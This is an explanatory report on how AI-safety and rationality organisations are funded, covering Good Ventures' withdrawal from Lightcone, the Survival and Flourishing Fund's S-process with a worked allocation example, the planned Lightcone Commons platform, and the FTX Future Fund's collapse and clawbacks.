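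A year after Lightcone's first appeal, Habryka (2025), in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, asked the public for about $2 million to get through 2026 and hoped for $3 million. He expected to close Lightcone and sell Lighthaven if donations came to less than $1.4 million and no one firmly promised more. SFF offered to add 12.5 cents to each dollar of the first $2.6 million donated, or at most $325,000. Moskovitz's 2026 offer to Lightcone Commons is for a grant round and does not replace the support that LessWrong lost.

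### An adviser's judgement and a donor's preference

Lightcone's loss of funding does not seem to reflect a judgement on the quality of its work. Good Ventures stressed that it had made the decision itself, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Habryka believed that most of Open Philanthropy's staff working on AI risk still thought LessWrong well worth funding. Moskovitz wrote that he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to defer to it. He did not want to be responsible for the rationality community "even if it seems to have positive EV", that is, even if he expected the grants to do good on balance.

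An applicant may therefore get no money because it failed to convince the adviser, because Good Ventures rejected a proposal the adviser supported, or because the adviser's staff expected Good Ventures to refuse and didn't spend time on the proposal. The applicant usually can't tell which of these happened, and only the first reason suggests it should improve its work.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, thought Habryka had oversimplified the change. Habryka had argued that, before 2024, outsiders could assume that most staff thought a rejected project was no better than the ones they recommended. Muehlhauser replied that this had never been true, because even the staff who worked on AI often disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never decided by majority vote.

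In October 2025 Open Philanthropy estimated that it could typically offer outside donors AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures was willing to fund. Good Ventures' preferences explain only part of this gap, since an outside dollar can also allow an organisation to accept more from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy was also trying to recruit donors, so it had a reason to choose a generous estimate. But even a twofold gap would mean that some rejected projects were considerably better than some that were funded.

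Berger said the withdrawal had led him to invest in advising other donors sooner than planned. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes "a surprising degree of early success" in that work. Habryka doubted that the work would change much. He put Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced at 95% or more and expected it to stay there. Muehlhauser disagreed, and other donors' one-fifth share in 2025 seems to support him. The comparison isn't exact, because Habryka left out grants that donors would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice. The part of other donors' money that went to global health also doesn't help an organisation like Lightcone.

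### Caution among organisations that kept their grants

Good Ventures' announcement, Open Philanthropy's grant record and Lightcone's accounts document the direct losses well. It is much harder to show that organisations that kept their grants became more cautious.

Habryka made the best-known claim of this kind in a LessWrong comment later in 2024. He wrote that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy would not fund AI policy work that was even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want the association. Habryka was confident that policy groups would avoid working with conservatives, since they might lose all their funding if they did.

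Habryka leads an organisation that lost its funding, and he thought Good Ventures' grants as a whole did more harm than good. He warned that he was partly speculating, and he named no group that had turned down a conservative partner. He mainly inferred his claim about grantees from the incentives he believed they faced. Further testimony comes from another person in that discussion, who minded political caution less than Habryka did. This person agreed that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to fund conservative work and described strong pressure on groups around it to check with others before acting.

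Muehlhauser responded soon after the US election in November 2024, confirming that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he said the limit was fuzzy, might change, and was far from a ban on anything slightly right of centre. His team regularly recommended conservative groups to other donors. Good Ventures itself funded plenty of work that involved Republicans, including fellows of the Horizon programme, and he expected it to fund more now that Republicans were about to control the White House and Congress.

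Muehlhauser works for the organisation under criticism, but his account of the limit deserves more weight because he, unlike Habryka, knew first-hand what Good Ventures had told his team. His account also makes the strong version of Habryka's claim unlikely, since many grantees evidently met Republicans and kept their funding.

His other argument is weaker. He said the shortage was of promising conservative projects rather than funding. His team had found only a few in years of searching, and millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for more. But a search would also find few projects if people were reluctant to start them for fear of losing their main donor. Habryka made a similar point, replying that earlier funding choices had kept Open Philanthropy from meeting many of the people who could do the work.

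Moskovitz once accepted that his decisions had caused "a chilling effect", but this adds little independent evidence because he was relying on Habryka's description of how Open Philanthropy's own staff felt. Better evidence would come from grantees who could describe, without risking their funding, a partner or topic they had dropped.

### Limits that nobody had written down

There is better evidence that grantees were uncertain about the rules than that they were cautious, because Moskovitz openly chose not to explain the rules fully. He wrote that critics in the effective altruism community used each new detail to start another argument, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". This may have saved him time, but grantees had to work out the limits from rumours and one another's rejections.

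One disagreement was over whether Good Ventures had stopped funding certain areas of work or certain organisations entirely. If it had only left areas of work, a group that studied both AI safety and digital minds would lose its money for digital minds and keep the rest. Habryka said several Open Philanthropy staff had told him that such a group could lose all its funding, with occasional exceptions if the excluded work was a small part of what it did. He called this a blacklist. The staff are unnamed, so his account is the only evidence for the exact rule. Moskovitz confirmed that he had first tried narrower cuts, but found he couldn't predict which grants would later trouble him and decided that "broad strokes" were necessary.

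A rule like that gives organisations a reason to avoid related topics, even ones Good Ventures doesn't object to. Habryka wondered whether AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded, would lose its support because it wanted to study AI sentience. He was guessing, and a director deciding whether to study the topic would have had to guess too.

Good Ventures relaxed some of the limits after about 15 months. On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that it was now open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as broad research on humanity's future, but would judge these case by case until he could develop clearer guidelines, which he hoped to do over time. In its appeal to new donors, published the next day, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) still described some conservative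 policy groups as a possible poor fit for Good Ventures. The two statements are compatible, but a conservative group could not tell from them whether Good Ventures would consider it. Berger did not mention the rationality community, and in December Habryka was still telling LessWrong readers that most large funders could not support Lightcone.

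## How Jaan Tallinn's fund divides his money

Jaan Tallinn was Lightcone's largest remaining donor after Good Ventures left. Unlike Coefficient Giving, his Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has each of its recommenders direct a separate share of his money, and he sets the size of each share. SFF calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process", because Tallinn and the recommenders can simulate many ways of delegating the money before he commits any of it.

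### From application to grant

The process has seven steps. Some details come from Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as a recommender four times and wrote at length about his first round, in 2021.

1. An organisation fills in a long form, which also serves as its request for a speculation grant. The deadline for the 2026 main round was 22 April.
2. A speculator, one of the grantors appointed by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, may approve a speculation grant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Tallinn gave him $200,000 to distribute to charities however he saw fit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees a place in the round only to applicants with a speculation grant. A recommender can add others, but over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.
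3. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant they evaluate. The curve shows the marginal value of money to that applicant, meaning how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding.
4. The recommenders meet to discuss the applicants and revise their curves until a deadline. The software helps them find their largest disagreements.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each one direct another dollar. These curves work as weights and determine each recommender's budget.
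6. The software computes the grants. In 2021 the recommenders' budgets took automated turns. On each turn the software gave $1,000 to whichever applicant that recommender valued most at the margin, counting the money the applicant had already received.
7. Tallinn can adjust the computed amounts. SFF then subtracts any speculation grant from the final figure.

If the speculation grant was larger than the round's final recommendation, the applicant keeps the larger amount. The Secure AI Project, for example, received a $520,000 speculation grant in 2025, and the round later recommended only $383,000. Such differences cost Tallinn $590,000 in total that year, a small price for getting money to applicants early. The full process takes six to eight months, and payment comes after that.

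### A worked example

Suppose recommender A has a budget of $150,000 and likes two applicants, X and Y. A thinks the first dollar to X is worth 10 units of good, and that the value falls steadily to zero at $200,000. The first dollar to Y is worth 6, and the value reaches zero at $120,000. If X receives *x* dollars and Y receives *y*, the marginal values are:

- for X, 10 − *x*/20,000
- for Y, 6 − *y*/20,000

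The software gives the first $80,000 to X, because until then another dollar to X is worth more than the first dollar to Y. At $80,000, both values are 6. Both curves fall at the same rate, so the software splits the remaining $70,000 evenly. X gets $115,000 and Y gets $35,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 4.25. If X already had a speculation grant of $20,000, SFF would pay it another $95,000.

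A second recommender, B, has $100,000 and wants to fund only a third applicant, Z. B values the first dollar to Z at 8 and each further dollar less, reaching zero at $160,000. B's whole budget goes to Z even if A thinks Z is useless or harmful, because A can only decline to fund it. The table shows this result and what happens if one thing changes.

| Situation | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has $150,000 and B has $100,000 | $115,000 | $35,000 | $100,000 |
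| Tallinn moves $50,000 from B to A | $140,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Y persuades A that it could use up to $240,000 | $103,000 | $47,000 | $100,000 |

In the second row, Z loses half its grant because Tallinn trusts B less, although nobody's opinion of Z has changed. An applicant with only one champion therefore depends on Tallinn's opinion of that champion as well as the champion's opinion of its work.

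The third row shows a problem that Mowshowitz noticed in 2021. Y gets a third more money because A's curve now falls more slowly, although A values Y's first dollar the same as before. He concluded that applicants should ask for a lot of money if they could make a credible case for spending it. In that round the software drew a straight line by default, and recommenders could only bend it. SFF was planning to let them draw any falling curve, which would reduce the problem if they took the time to do so.

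Recommenders can also affect one another's budgets. If a third recommender put $40,000 into X, A's share of X's grant would fall to $95,000 and A's grant to Y would rise to $55,000. A therefore has a reason to understate how much X deserves, in the hope that a colleague will pay. Mowshowitz saw many opportunities for this strategy but thought his colleagues were trying to cooperate, which would be hard for anyone outside the panel to check.

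### One champion or broad support

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. This helps unusual work that a majority vote might reject, but it also makes mistakes more likely. Suppose six recommenders each have a 10% chance of wrongly backing a harmful project. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one backs it is 47%, and with twelve recommenders it is 72%. The true risk is probably lower, because recommenders discuss the applicants and often take one another's warnings seriously. Mowshowitz recalled several organisations that lost likely funding in 2021 after others on the panel called them harmful.

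SFF once let any recommender who objected to a grant keep it off the public list, though Tallinn would still pay it. The 2021 panel unanimously gave up this power, partly because staying silent about a grant might have looked like endorsing it. SFF now marks disputed grants with asterisks. In 2025, a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio stayed on the list even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned it.

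The 2025 round also included software that SFF calls the Synthetic Mean Recommender. It averaged all the human recommenders' curves and had its own budget to allocate using that average. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, and helped applicants that many recommenders liked moderately. FAR.AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way. Even so, about a third of the grants on the 2025 list came entirely from one of the round's three groups of recommenders.

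### The 2025 round

SFF recommended $34.33 million in 2025, more than the $10–20 million it had expected to distribute. Its twelve recommenders worked in three tracks. The Freedom Track was meant to look especially for work against concentrated authority, and the Fairness Track for uses of AI that help people with little power. The Main Track had no special theme. All twelve recommenders could evaluate any application.

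| Source of the recommendation | People | Expected, $m | Recommended, $m | Average per person, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | 6–12 | 14.97 | 2.5 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | 2–4 | 13.99 | 4.7 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 2–4 | 1.80 | 0.6 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | no estimate | 3.58 | – |

Three people on the Freedom Track directed 41% of the money, at least three and a half times what SFF had expected. They were Mowshowitz, the technology ethicist Nell Watson and a third who chose to stay anonymous. On average, each directed nearly eight times as much as a Fairness Track recommender. Mowshowitz reported that in 2021 the recommender with the most money directed only about twice as much as the one with the least.

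The Freedom Track's success had little to do with its theme. Applications that asked for consideration on freedom grounds alone received $1.11 million from the whole panel, and those that asked on both freedom and fairness grounds received $10.71 million. Even if the Freedom Track had supplied all $11.82 million, more than $2 million of its money would have gone to applications that never mentioned freedom. The most likely explanation is that Tallinn found the choices of the track's three members more convincing than the others'. SFF gives totals for each track but not Tallinn's weights or the amount each person directed, so its figures don't show whether one member accounted for most of the track's total.

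Some organisations owed nearly all their SFF money to these three people. PIBBSS, which supports AI safety research that draws on the study of natural and social systems, got $1.002 million of its $1.014 million from them. SFF tells applicants that past funding doesn't mean they will get more, since a new panel may disagree with the last one. PIBBSS could therefore lose most of its SFF funding even if Tallinn stayed in the field and nobody thought its work had got worse.

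### MIRI and conflicts of interest

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with AI risk, got $1.607 million in the same round. Two of its leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were Main Track recommenders. The Main Track gave MIRI only $46,000, or 0.3% of the money that track directed, and the other $1.561 million came from the Freedom Track, which gave MIRI 11% of the money it directed.

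Under the 2021 conflict-of-interest rule, as Mowshowitz described it, recommenders looked through the applications and declared any conflicts, and the panel voted on each declaration at its first meeting. A recommender with a confirmed conflict could answer questions about the organisation but couldn't otherwise discuss it or fund it. The panel excluded Mowshowitz from decisions about Lightcone under this rule, which he thought cost Lightcone a fair amount of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) shows that Habryka was on the same panel.

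SFF's 2025 announcement doesn't mention a rule on conflicts of interest. If the 2021 rule still applied, Bourgon and Soares could not have funded MIRI from their own budgets, and the $46,000 came from the other four Main Track recommenders. The figures fit that explanation, but they would look the same if those four weren't keen on MIRI. They don't suggest that Bourgon or Soares steered money to their own employer.

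But recusal solves only part of the problem. Mowshowitz thought the rule mattered less than one might expect, because other recommenders can fund an organisation when one is recused. Those recommenders have just spent weeks working with the person who runs the organisation. The recused recommender also still has a full budget to allocate to other organisations, including those that compete with their own for staff and donors.

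Some conflicts are less direct. The Main Track recommended $251,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, and MIRI is one of two charities that receive the programme's grant on its behalf. The published figures don't show whether Bourgon or Soares had any part in that decision. SFF could settle most of these doubts by publishing which recommenders recused themselves from which applications, though it would have to protect those who want to stay anonymous.

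### Totals that applicants cannot predict

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) usually distributes more than it expects to. The figures for 2021 to 2024 in this table come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

| Round | Expected, $m | Total, $m |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | 8–12 | 9.6 |
| First half of 2022 | 5–10 | 8.1 |
| Second half of 2022 | 8 | 10.0 |
| First half of 2023 | 10 | 21.0 |
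| Second half of 2023 | 9–21 | 21.3 |
| 2024, main round | 5–15 | 19.9 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.9 |
| 2026, main round | 14–28 | 63.1 |

The total for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million that Habryka's programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organised. The 2026 estimate comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, which named Tallinn as the only funder. Dustin Moskovitz joined later, which explains most of the excess over the estimate, but Tallinn's own $34.1 million was also well above the top of the estimated range.

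Applicants have good reason to welcome these surprises, but the pattern also shows that the estimates don't bind Tallinn, who could just as easily spend less than expected. A charity that expects most of its income from SFF can't make firm hiring plans until the round ends, which may be several months into its financial year.

The 2026 round also had three smaller theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with expected budgets of $2–4 million each. SFF said it wanted to support work its earlier rounds had seldom funded. Each theme has its own recommenders, so Tallinn can broaden what SFF funds without persuading the main panel.

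### What recommenders say about the process

In 2021 Mowshowitz thought SFF had more money than good projects to spend it on. He wrote that any one recommender in control of the whole $9.6 million would have returned a substantial part of it, and that the panel came close to spending it all only by combining everyone's choices. The decision was therefore close to pass or fail for most applicants, and an organisation could pass by seeming competent, fitting a familiar cause and making nobody uncomfortable. Knowing the right people also helped, because the recommenders had little time to investigate strangers and relied on what they or their friends already thought. Most of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, although SFF has no official tie to the movement.

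The recommenders' judgements can be only partly independent, because six people who know the same organisations and have heard the same gossip may reach similar conclusions even when each controls a separate budget. Mowshowitz tried to persuade his colleagues of some broader worries about the movement and thought he had mostly failed.

By 2026 recommenders were short of time. The most detailed public criticism came from Zach Stein-Perlman, a first-time recommender that year, in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFF had told recommenders to expect about 30 hours of work, but he found that the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to spend an hour scoring his interest in about 150–200 applications. The applications were so long that he probably didn't read any in full, and recommenders often used AI summaries instead.

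Stein-Perlman also doubted that the curves always reflected what recommenders believed. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed some of them after Stein-Perlman objected. A recommender who thought this example might be about them said the figure made more sense in context but agreed with the overall criticism. Since even an experienced recommender's curves needed correcting, smaller errors have probably affected grants without anyone noticing.

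He thought recommenders paid too little attention to whether Good Ventures would have funded a project anyway. If it would have, SFF's grant mostly saves Good Ventures money, and a project that Good Ventures won't fund goes unfunded. SFF is most useful as a counterweight when it funds projects that the largest donor has refused. Recommenders can't easily do that without knowing Good Ventures' plans, and Stein-Perlman said they don't normally see what professional grantmakers know.

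In a reply, a representative of SFF's operator disputed several details. The representative said that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and skim the rest, and that they did divide up the deeper investigations. In response to Stein-Perlman's claim that the software regularly deleted his work, the representative cited an edit log showing one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had been cut short. The representative also said speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May, which helps applicants who can't wait five months for a decision, and defended the long application form as a way to discourage careless applications.

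The main complaint still holds after these corrections. The number of applications had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year, and a recommender who spent 30 hours on 200 applications would have nine minutes for each. If the twelve planned recommenders had each worked exactly 30 hours, they would have directed about $175,000 per hour of work. Mowshowitz, who served again in 2026, considered Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms valid and wrote that the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. His overall opinion was still favourable. He has some reason to be generous, since he received SFF's unconditional gift in 2024, but he was also blunt about SFF's faults.

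Stein-Perlman guessed that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and he thought SFF was substantially better than nothing. These are one insider's impressions, since no one has compared the results of SFF's grants with those of another funder.

### How much power the method gives away

The strongest evidence that recommenders have real influence is the Freedom Track's $14 million. Tallinn had not planned to let three people direct that much, and they seem to have changed his mind. The grants also vary widely. Habryka's examples include legal rights for rivers, longevity research and a group that encourages people to have more children. One adviser with a settled strategy would be unlikely to recommend all of these.

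Tallinn has some control at almost every stage. He or an SFF adviser picks the speculators, and he publishes the priorities that recommenders are supposed to consider. SFF draws up the list of candidate recommenders with its funders. In 2021 Tallinn picked the candidates himself, then selected the panel using a mix of his own criteria and chance. He sets the weights after seeing how the recommenders want to spend the money, and he can adjust the grants afterwards. SFF also says funders can still make grants the process didn't endorse.

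Recommenders know this and may avoid projects they expect Tallinn to dislike, even without being told to. Mowshowitz wrote that a recommender who went "sufficiently rogue" could lose much of their budget and any chance of a later invitation. He was also unsure how far to follow his own values and how far to guess at Tallinn's, since it was Tallinn's money.

Stein-Perlman counted this control as one of SFF's successes because it keeps the giving close to what the funders want. He is right from a donor's point of view, and this may be why Tallinn has been willing to use the system for so long. But it also means that having many recommenders does little to protect a charity's finances from dependence on one person. If SFF provides 80% of a charity's income and Tallinn is the only funder, the charity's dependence share is 80% even if twelve recommenders supported it, because all twelve budgets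 would disappear if he stopped giving.

SFF's method makes a grant less dependent on any single evaluator's opinion, although the grant still depends just as much on the donor's willingness to pay. A charity that fails to convince one recommender can try the others in the same round, and it may meet a new panel the next year. At Coefficient Giving, an unconvinced programme officer may still be in charge when the charity applies again.

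Adding a second funder to an SFF round changes it more than adding another recommender, because applicants then have two people who can each decide to fund them. Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation funded the 2021 round, but by 2025 Tallinn was the only funder. When Moskovitz joined in 2026, he and Tallinn divided their money differently, as their unequal shares of Epoch AI's grant show.

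### Lightcone Commons

In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka, who helped build SFF's software with his team, announced a platform meant to bring many more funders into the basic S-process. It is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. He plans a round every three months and has dropped several of SFF's requirements, including the speculation grant and compulsory meetings. Evaluators, his term for recommenders, can ignore applications outside their expertise, which should reduce the overload SFF had in 2026.

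Each funder ranks projects, evaluators or both in the order they would spend their money. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose Tallinn has $10 million in the round and Moskovitz has $5 million. If both want a project to have $300,000, Tallinn pays $200,000 and Moskovitz pays $100,000. If Moskovitz wants it to have only $150,000, Tallinn pays $100,000 of that amount and Moskovitz pays $50,000. Tallinn then pays the other $150,000 alone.

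Under the same rule, if Moskovitz withdrew before the end of the round and Tallinn still ranked the project highly, the software would charge Tallinn the full $300,000. The projects at the bottom of Tallinn's list would then get less money. A project that only Moskovitz wanted would get nothing. The platform can therefore protect a charity from the loss of one donor, but only if another donor already values its work and has enough money.

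When a round ends, funders lock in their decisions and promise to pay within two months. Habryka will bar any funder who breaks that promise from future rounds and try to find a replacement. This makes the grants in a finished round fairly secure, but it does nothing to keep a funder for the next round.

#### Who pays for the first round

Habryka's first, tentative list of funders added up to about $24.3 million.

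| Funder | Offer, $m |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | 10 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about 5 |
| Two anonymous donors | at least 5 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about 2 |
| ARM Fund | about 2 |
| Two smaller donors | about 0.3 |

Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about 62% of the total, compared with all of SFF's main round. But Tallinn would give his $10 million only if other funders gave $10 million between them, and without Moskovitz the others on the list offered about $9.3 million. If Moskovitz had dropped out and nobody had replaced him or given more, the round could have lost $15 million instead of $5 million. Tallinn might have relaxed the condition, and the anonymous donors might have given more than their minimum. A condition like this encourages new donors to join, but it also puts more of the round's money at risk if one of them leaves.

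Evaluators normally earn 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000. The platform takes a further 3%, though Habryka reduces both fees for the largest funders. The evaluators' fee could attract better evaluators and pay for more careful work than SFF's recommenders have time for, but it also rewards evaluators for recommending that money be granted now rather than kept for a better opportunity. In SFF's 2021 round, recommenders could choose a "hold" option that returned money to the funders.

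Conflicts of interest may be harder to manage on the platform than at SFF. The evaluators for the first round include Habryka himself, Soares of MIRI and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Habryka places no restrictions on which organisations an evaluator may recommend. Instead, he lets every funder and evaluator see, by default, how each evaluator has ranked the projects, so a funder who notices someone favouring their own employer can stop following that person's advice. This should work reasonably well for funders who read the rankings, but Habryka expects those who rely on an evaluator they already trust to need as little as two or three hours, which leaves little time for such checks.

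Habryka scheduled the first recommendations for around 23 October 2026. Moskovitz offered $10 million for the first year, with about half for the first round and the rest only if that round went well.

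## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022

Before Good Ventures withdrew from Lightcone, the FTX Future Fund, another of Lightcone's large donors, had collapsed within days. The fund got its money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had taken customers' money to pay for risky bets at his hedge fund, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

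### What the Future Fund paid for

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). By mid-June it had committed about $132 million, roughly seven times what SFF recommended in all of 2022.

| Who chose the grants, to mid-June 2022 | Grants and investments | $m |
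|---|---|---|
| Fund staff, on their own initiative | 25 | 73 |
| More than 100 outside "regrantors" | 168 | 31 |
| Fund staff, from an open call with over 1,700 applications | 69 | 27 |

Each regrantor had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and the staff usually approved a proposal within 72 hours. As with SFF's recommenders, all the money came from one source, so the regrantors all lost their budgets at the same time.

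About $20 million of the June total went to work on AI and $30 million to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes, in 106 grants. Another $34 million went to effective altruism projects. The Future Fund also gave money to other funders, including Longview Philanthropy, to make grants of their own. A charity with money from both Longview and the Future Fund might have thought it had two independent donors when Bankman-Fried partly funded both.

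Estimates of the Future Fund's final commitments differ. Fortune gives $160 million in awards by 1 September. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) counts the $160 million as the staff's commitments only and adds $50 million from regrantors. A person familiar with the fund told Bloomberg that about $90 million of the promised money would never arrive. If so, the fund left between 43% and 56% of its commitments unpaid, depending on the total used.

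Bloomberg tried to contact roughly 200 recipients from the Future Fund's incomplete public list. Many did not work on existential risk, and nobody has counted how many of the existential-risk organisations had built their budgets around the money. The most exposed group probably numbered a few dozen. By June, 41 grants of $500,000 or more totalled $109 million, while 119 grants below $50,000 totalled only $2 million.

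### The first weeks

The Future Fund's five-person team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned as FTX failed. They wrote in their resignation letter that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. They also had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that financed the fund.

Multi-year promises gave grantees little protection. ProPublica, a news organisation with a grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, learned that its payments for April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. Grantees waiting for money from FTX could at best hope to join its many creditors, whereas Good Ventures was still solvent when it left some fields in 2024 and could pay what it had already promised.

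Even grants that had already been paid were hard to use. 1Day Sooner, which works on pandemic preparedness, had received $350,000 in August. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had not spent the money and had no immediate plans to. It had already spent an earlier $25,000 from North Dimension, one of the companies in the bankruptcy. Some university researchers were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by ABI (2023).

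A few organisations had avoided the problem by declining grants. Our World in Data turned down $7.5 million after starting its checks on the donor, and the research organisation MITRE turned down $485,000. Neither explained why. A lawyer who advises non-profits told Bloomberg that charities couldn't be expected to spot a fraud that large professional investors had missed.

Habryka had heard warnings, though none about fraud on this scale. In the discussion under Beckstead and colleagues' letter, he wrote that almost everyone he had asked told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people. Lightcone took the grants anyway, partly because Habryka expected more freedom than other funders would allow. He chose a different funder for a property loan that would have tied Lightcone to its lender for years. His account suggests that dependence on one cautious donor can make a charity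 more willing to accept money from a riskier one.

### Claims for money already paid

When a company goes bankrupt, its estate gathers what the company owned and divides it among the creditors. US bankruptcy law also lets the estate reclaim some payments from the two years before the bankruptcy. It can do so if the company made the payment to cheat its creditors, even if the recipient didn't know, or if the company was insolvent and got too little in return. A donation by an insolvent company easily meets the second condition, because the donor gets nothing of similar value back. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX went bankrupt, so all its grants fell within the two years.

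An honest supplier can usually keep a payment up to the value of the goods it delivered, but a charity rarely has that defence. If a charity had received $400,000 in April 2022 and spent $350,000 of it by November, the estate could still claim the full $400,000, and the charity would have to find most of it from other donors' money. People who had received part of the grant from the charity might have had stronger defences.

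The estate's lawyers listed over 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. They pursued the largest first and decided the smallest were not worth the legal costs. By May 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing them. The estate expected to have $14.7–16.5 billion for creditors, according to Claims Journal's *FTX Cleared to Repay Billions in Settlements After Bankruptcy Plan OK* (2024), so the charities' money made up less than half a percent of that total.

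The best-documented settlements involved Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the United States and Britain that at the time hosted effective altruism projects such as the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

- Effective Ventures US agreed to pay $22.5 million. Habryka drew attention to the court motion, which set the payment at 100% of what the charity had received from FTX in 2022.
- Effective Ventures UK returned $4,246,503, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024).

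Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the American settlement. Effective Ventures said it had used money originally from FTX and other money whose donor had approved this use. It promised that new donations would not pay for the settlements.

Two trustees of the British charity had ties to FTX. One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent, and the other was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission found that these roles made it unclear whom they were acting for at any given time, but it found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money. Both resigned during the inquiry. Effective Ventures later decided to turn its projects into separate legal entities, partly because the events of 2022 had shown the drawbacks of keeping so many together.

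Lightcone's dispute was harder to settle. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* reported that the estate demanded $5 million that it said had helped buy the hotel that became Lighthaven. Habryka said Lightcone had received only about $4 million and had spent nearly all of it on other work, mostly its offices, LessWrong and a forum for AI alignment research. He also said that Lightcone had offered the estate a large part of its assets and cash, and that the estate had rejected the offer without making a counter-offer.

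The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe, chose to return its grant. In *Funding from FTX*, ARC called this a "particularly straightforward decision" because most of the money was unspent and other supporters were ready to fill the gap. It thought the moral question of whether to return the money was harder for groups that had spent their grants and were less likely to raise more.

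The FTX estate's deadline for new lawsuits passed in November 2024. By then, some charities had been unsure for two years whether they would have to repay money they had already spent.

### How the remaining donors responded

Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth for about a month and a half. It still made some urgent grants and honoured its existing promises. It also invited applications from FTX's former grantees, which Stern announced in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*.

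Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy's longtermist work, which aims to improve the distant future and includes work on existential risk. He used the pause in most new funding commitments to set a higher standard for grants, and he describes the method in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023).

1. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders, by roughly how much good each did per dollar.
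2. They estimated how much they could spend each year if the available capital had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return after inflation, spending 8% of the initial capital each year uses it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% uses it up in about 50.
3. They divided the ranked grants into tiers and chose a cut-off that gave a sustainable total. They would fund everything in the top four tiers, and grants in the fifth under certain conditions.

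About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist grant dollars fell in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky took 55% as a reasonable estimate of the share that would still qualify, but stressed that the other 45% had not been bad grants. He also expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder. The collapse therefore threatened some organisations that had never received FTX money, since they now had to compete with its former grantees for Open Philanthropy's funding.

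Open Philanthropy's higher bar was partly a choice. Karnofsky estimated that it could have roughly doubled its spending before it was on course to use up its capital in about 20 years. Some people urged it to spend more for a year or so, because closing projects that were already staffed would waste the investment in them. Others replied that a grant from FTX didn't prove a project was worth saving, and suggested three months of funding to help people move on. Karnofsky preferred to leave room for growth. He expected more groups than usual to lose their funding, but said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give them time to plan.

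Tallinn's response is less well documented. SFF's rounds distributed more than twice as much in 2023 as in 2022, partly because of Lightspeed Grants. Some of this money must have reached organisations that FTX had funded, but the totals don't show how much of it was emergency help.

### Fortunes that fall together

The three donors made their money in different businesses, but their wealth fell at the same time. Meta's shares and Bitcoin each lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. Open Philanthropy cited the fall in Meta's share price as another reason for its higher bar for grants. It also said Meta was a smaller part of Moskovitz and Tuna's portfolio than some people assumed, and that public estimates of their wealth left out money already in foundations.

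Tallinn promised to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, so the promised minimum halves if that price halves. The minimum for 2024 was $42 million, and he gave well above it.

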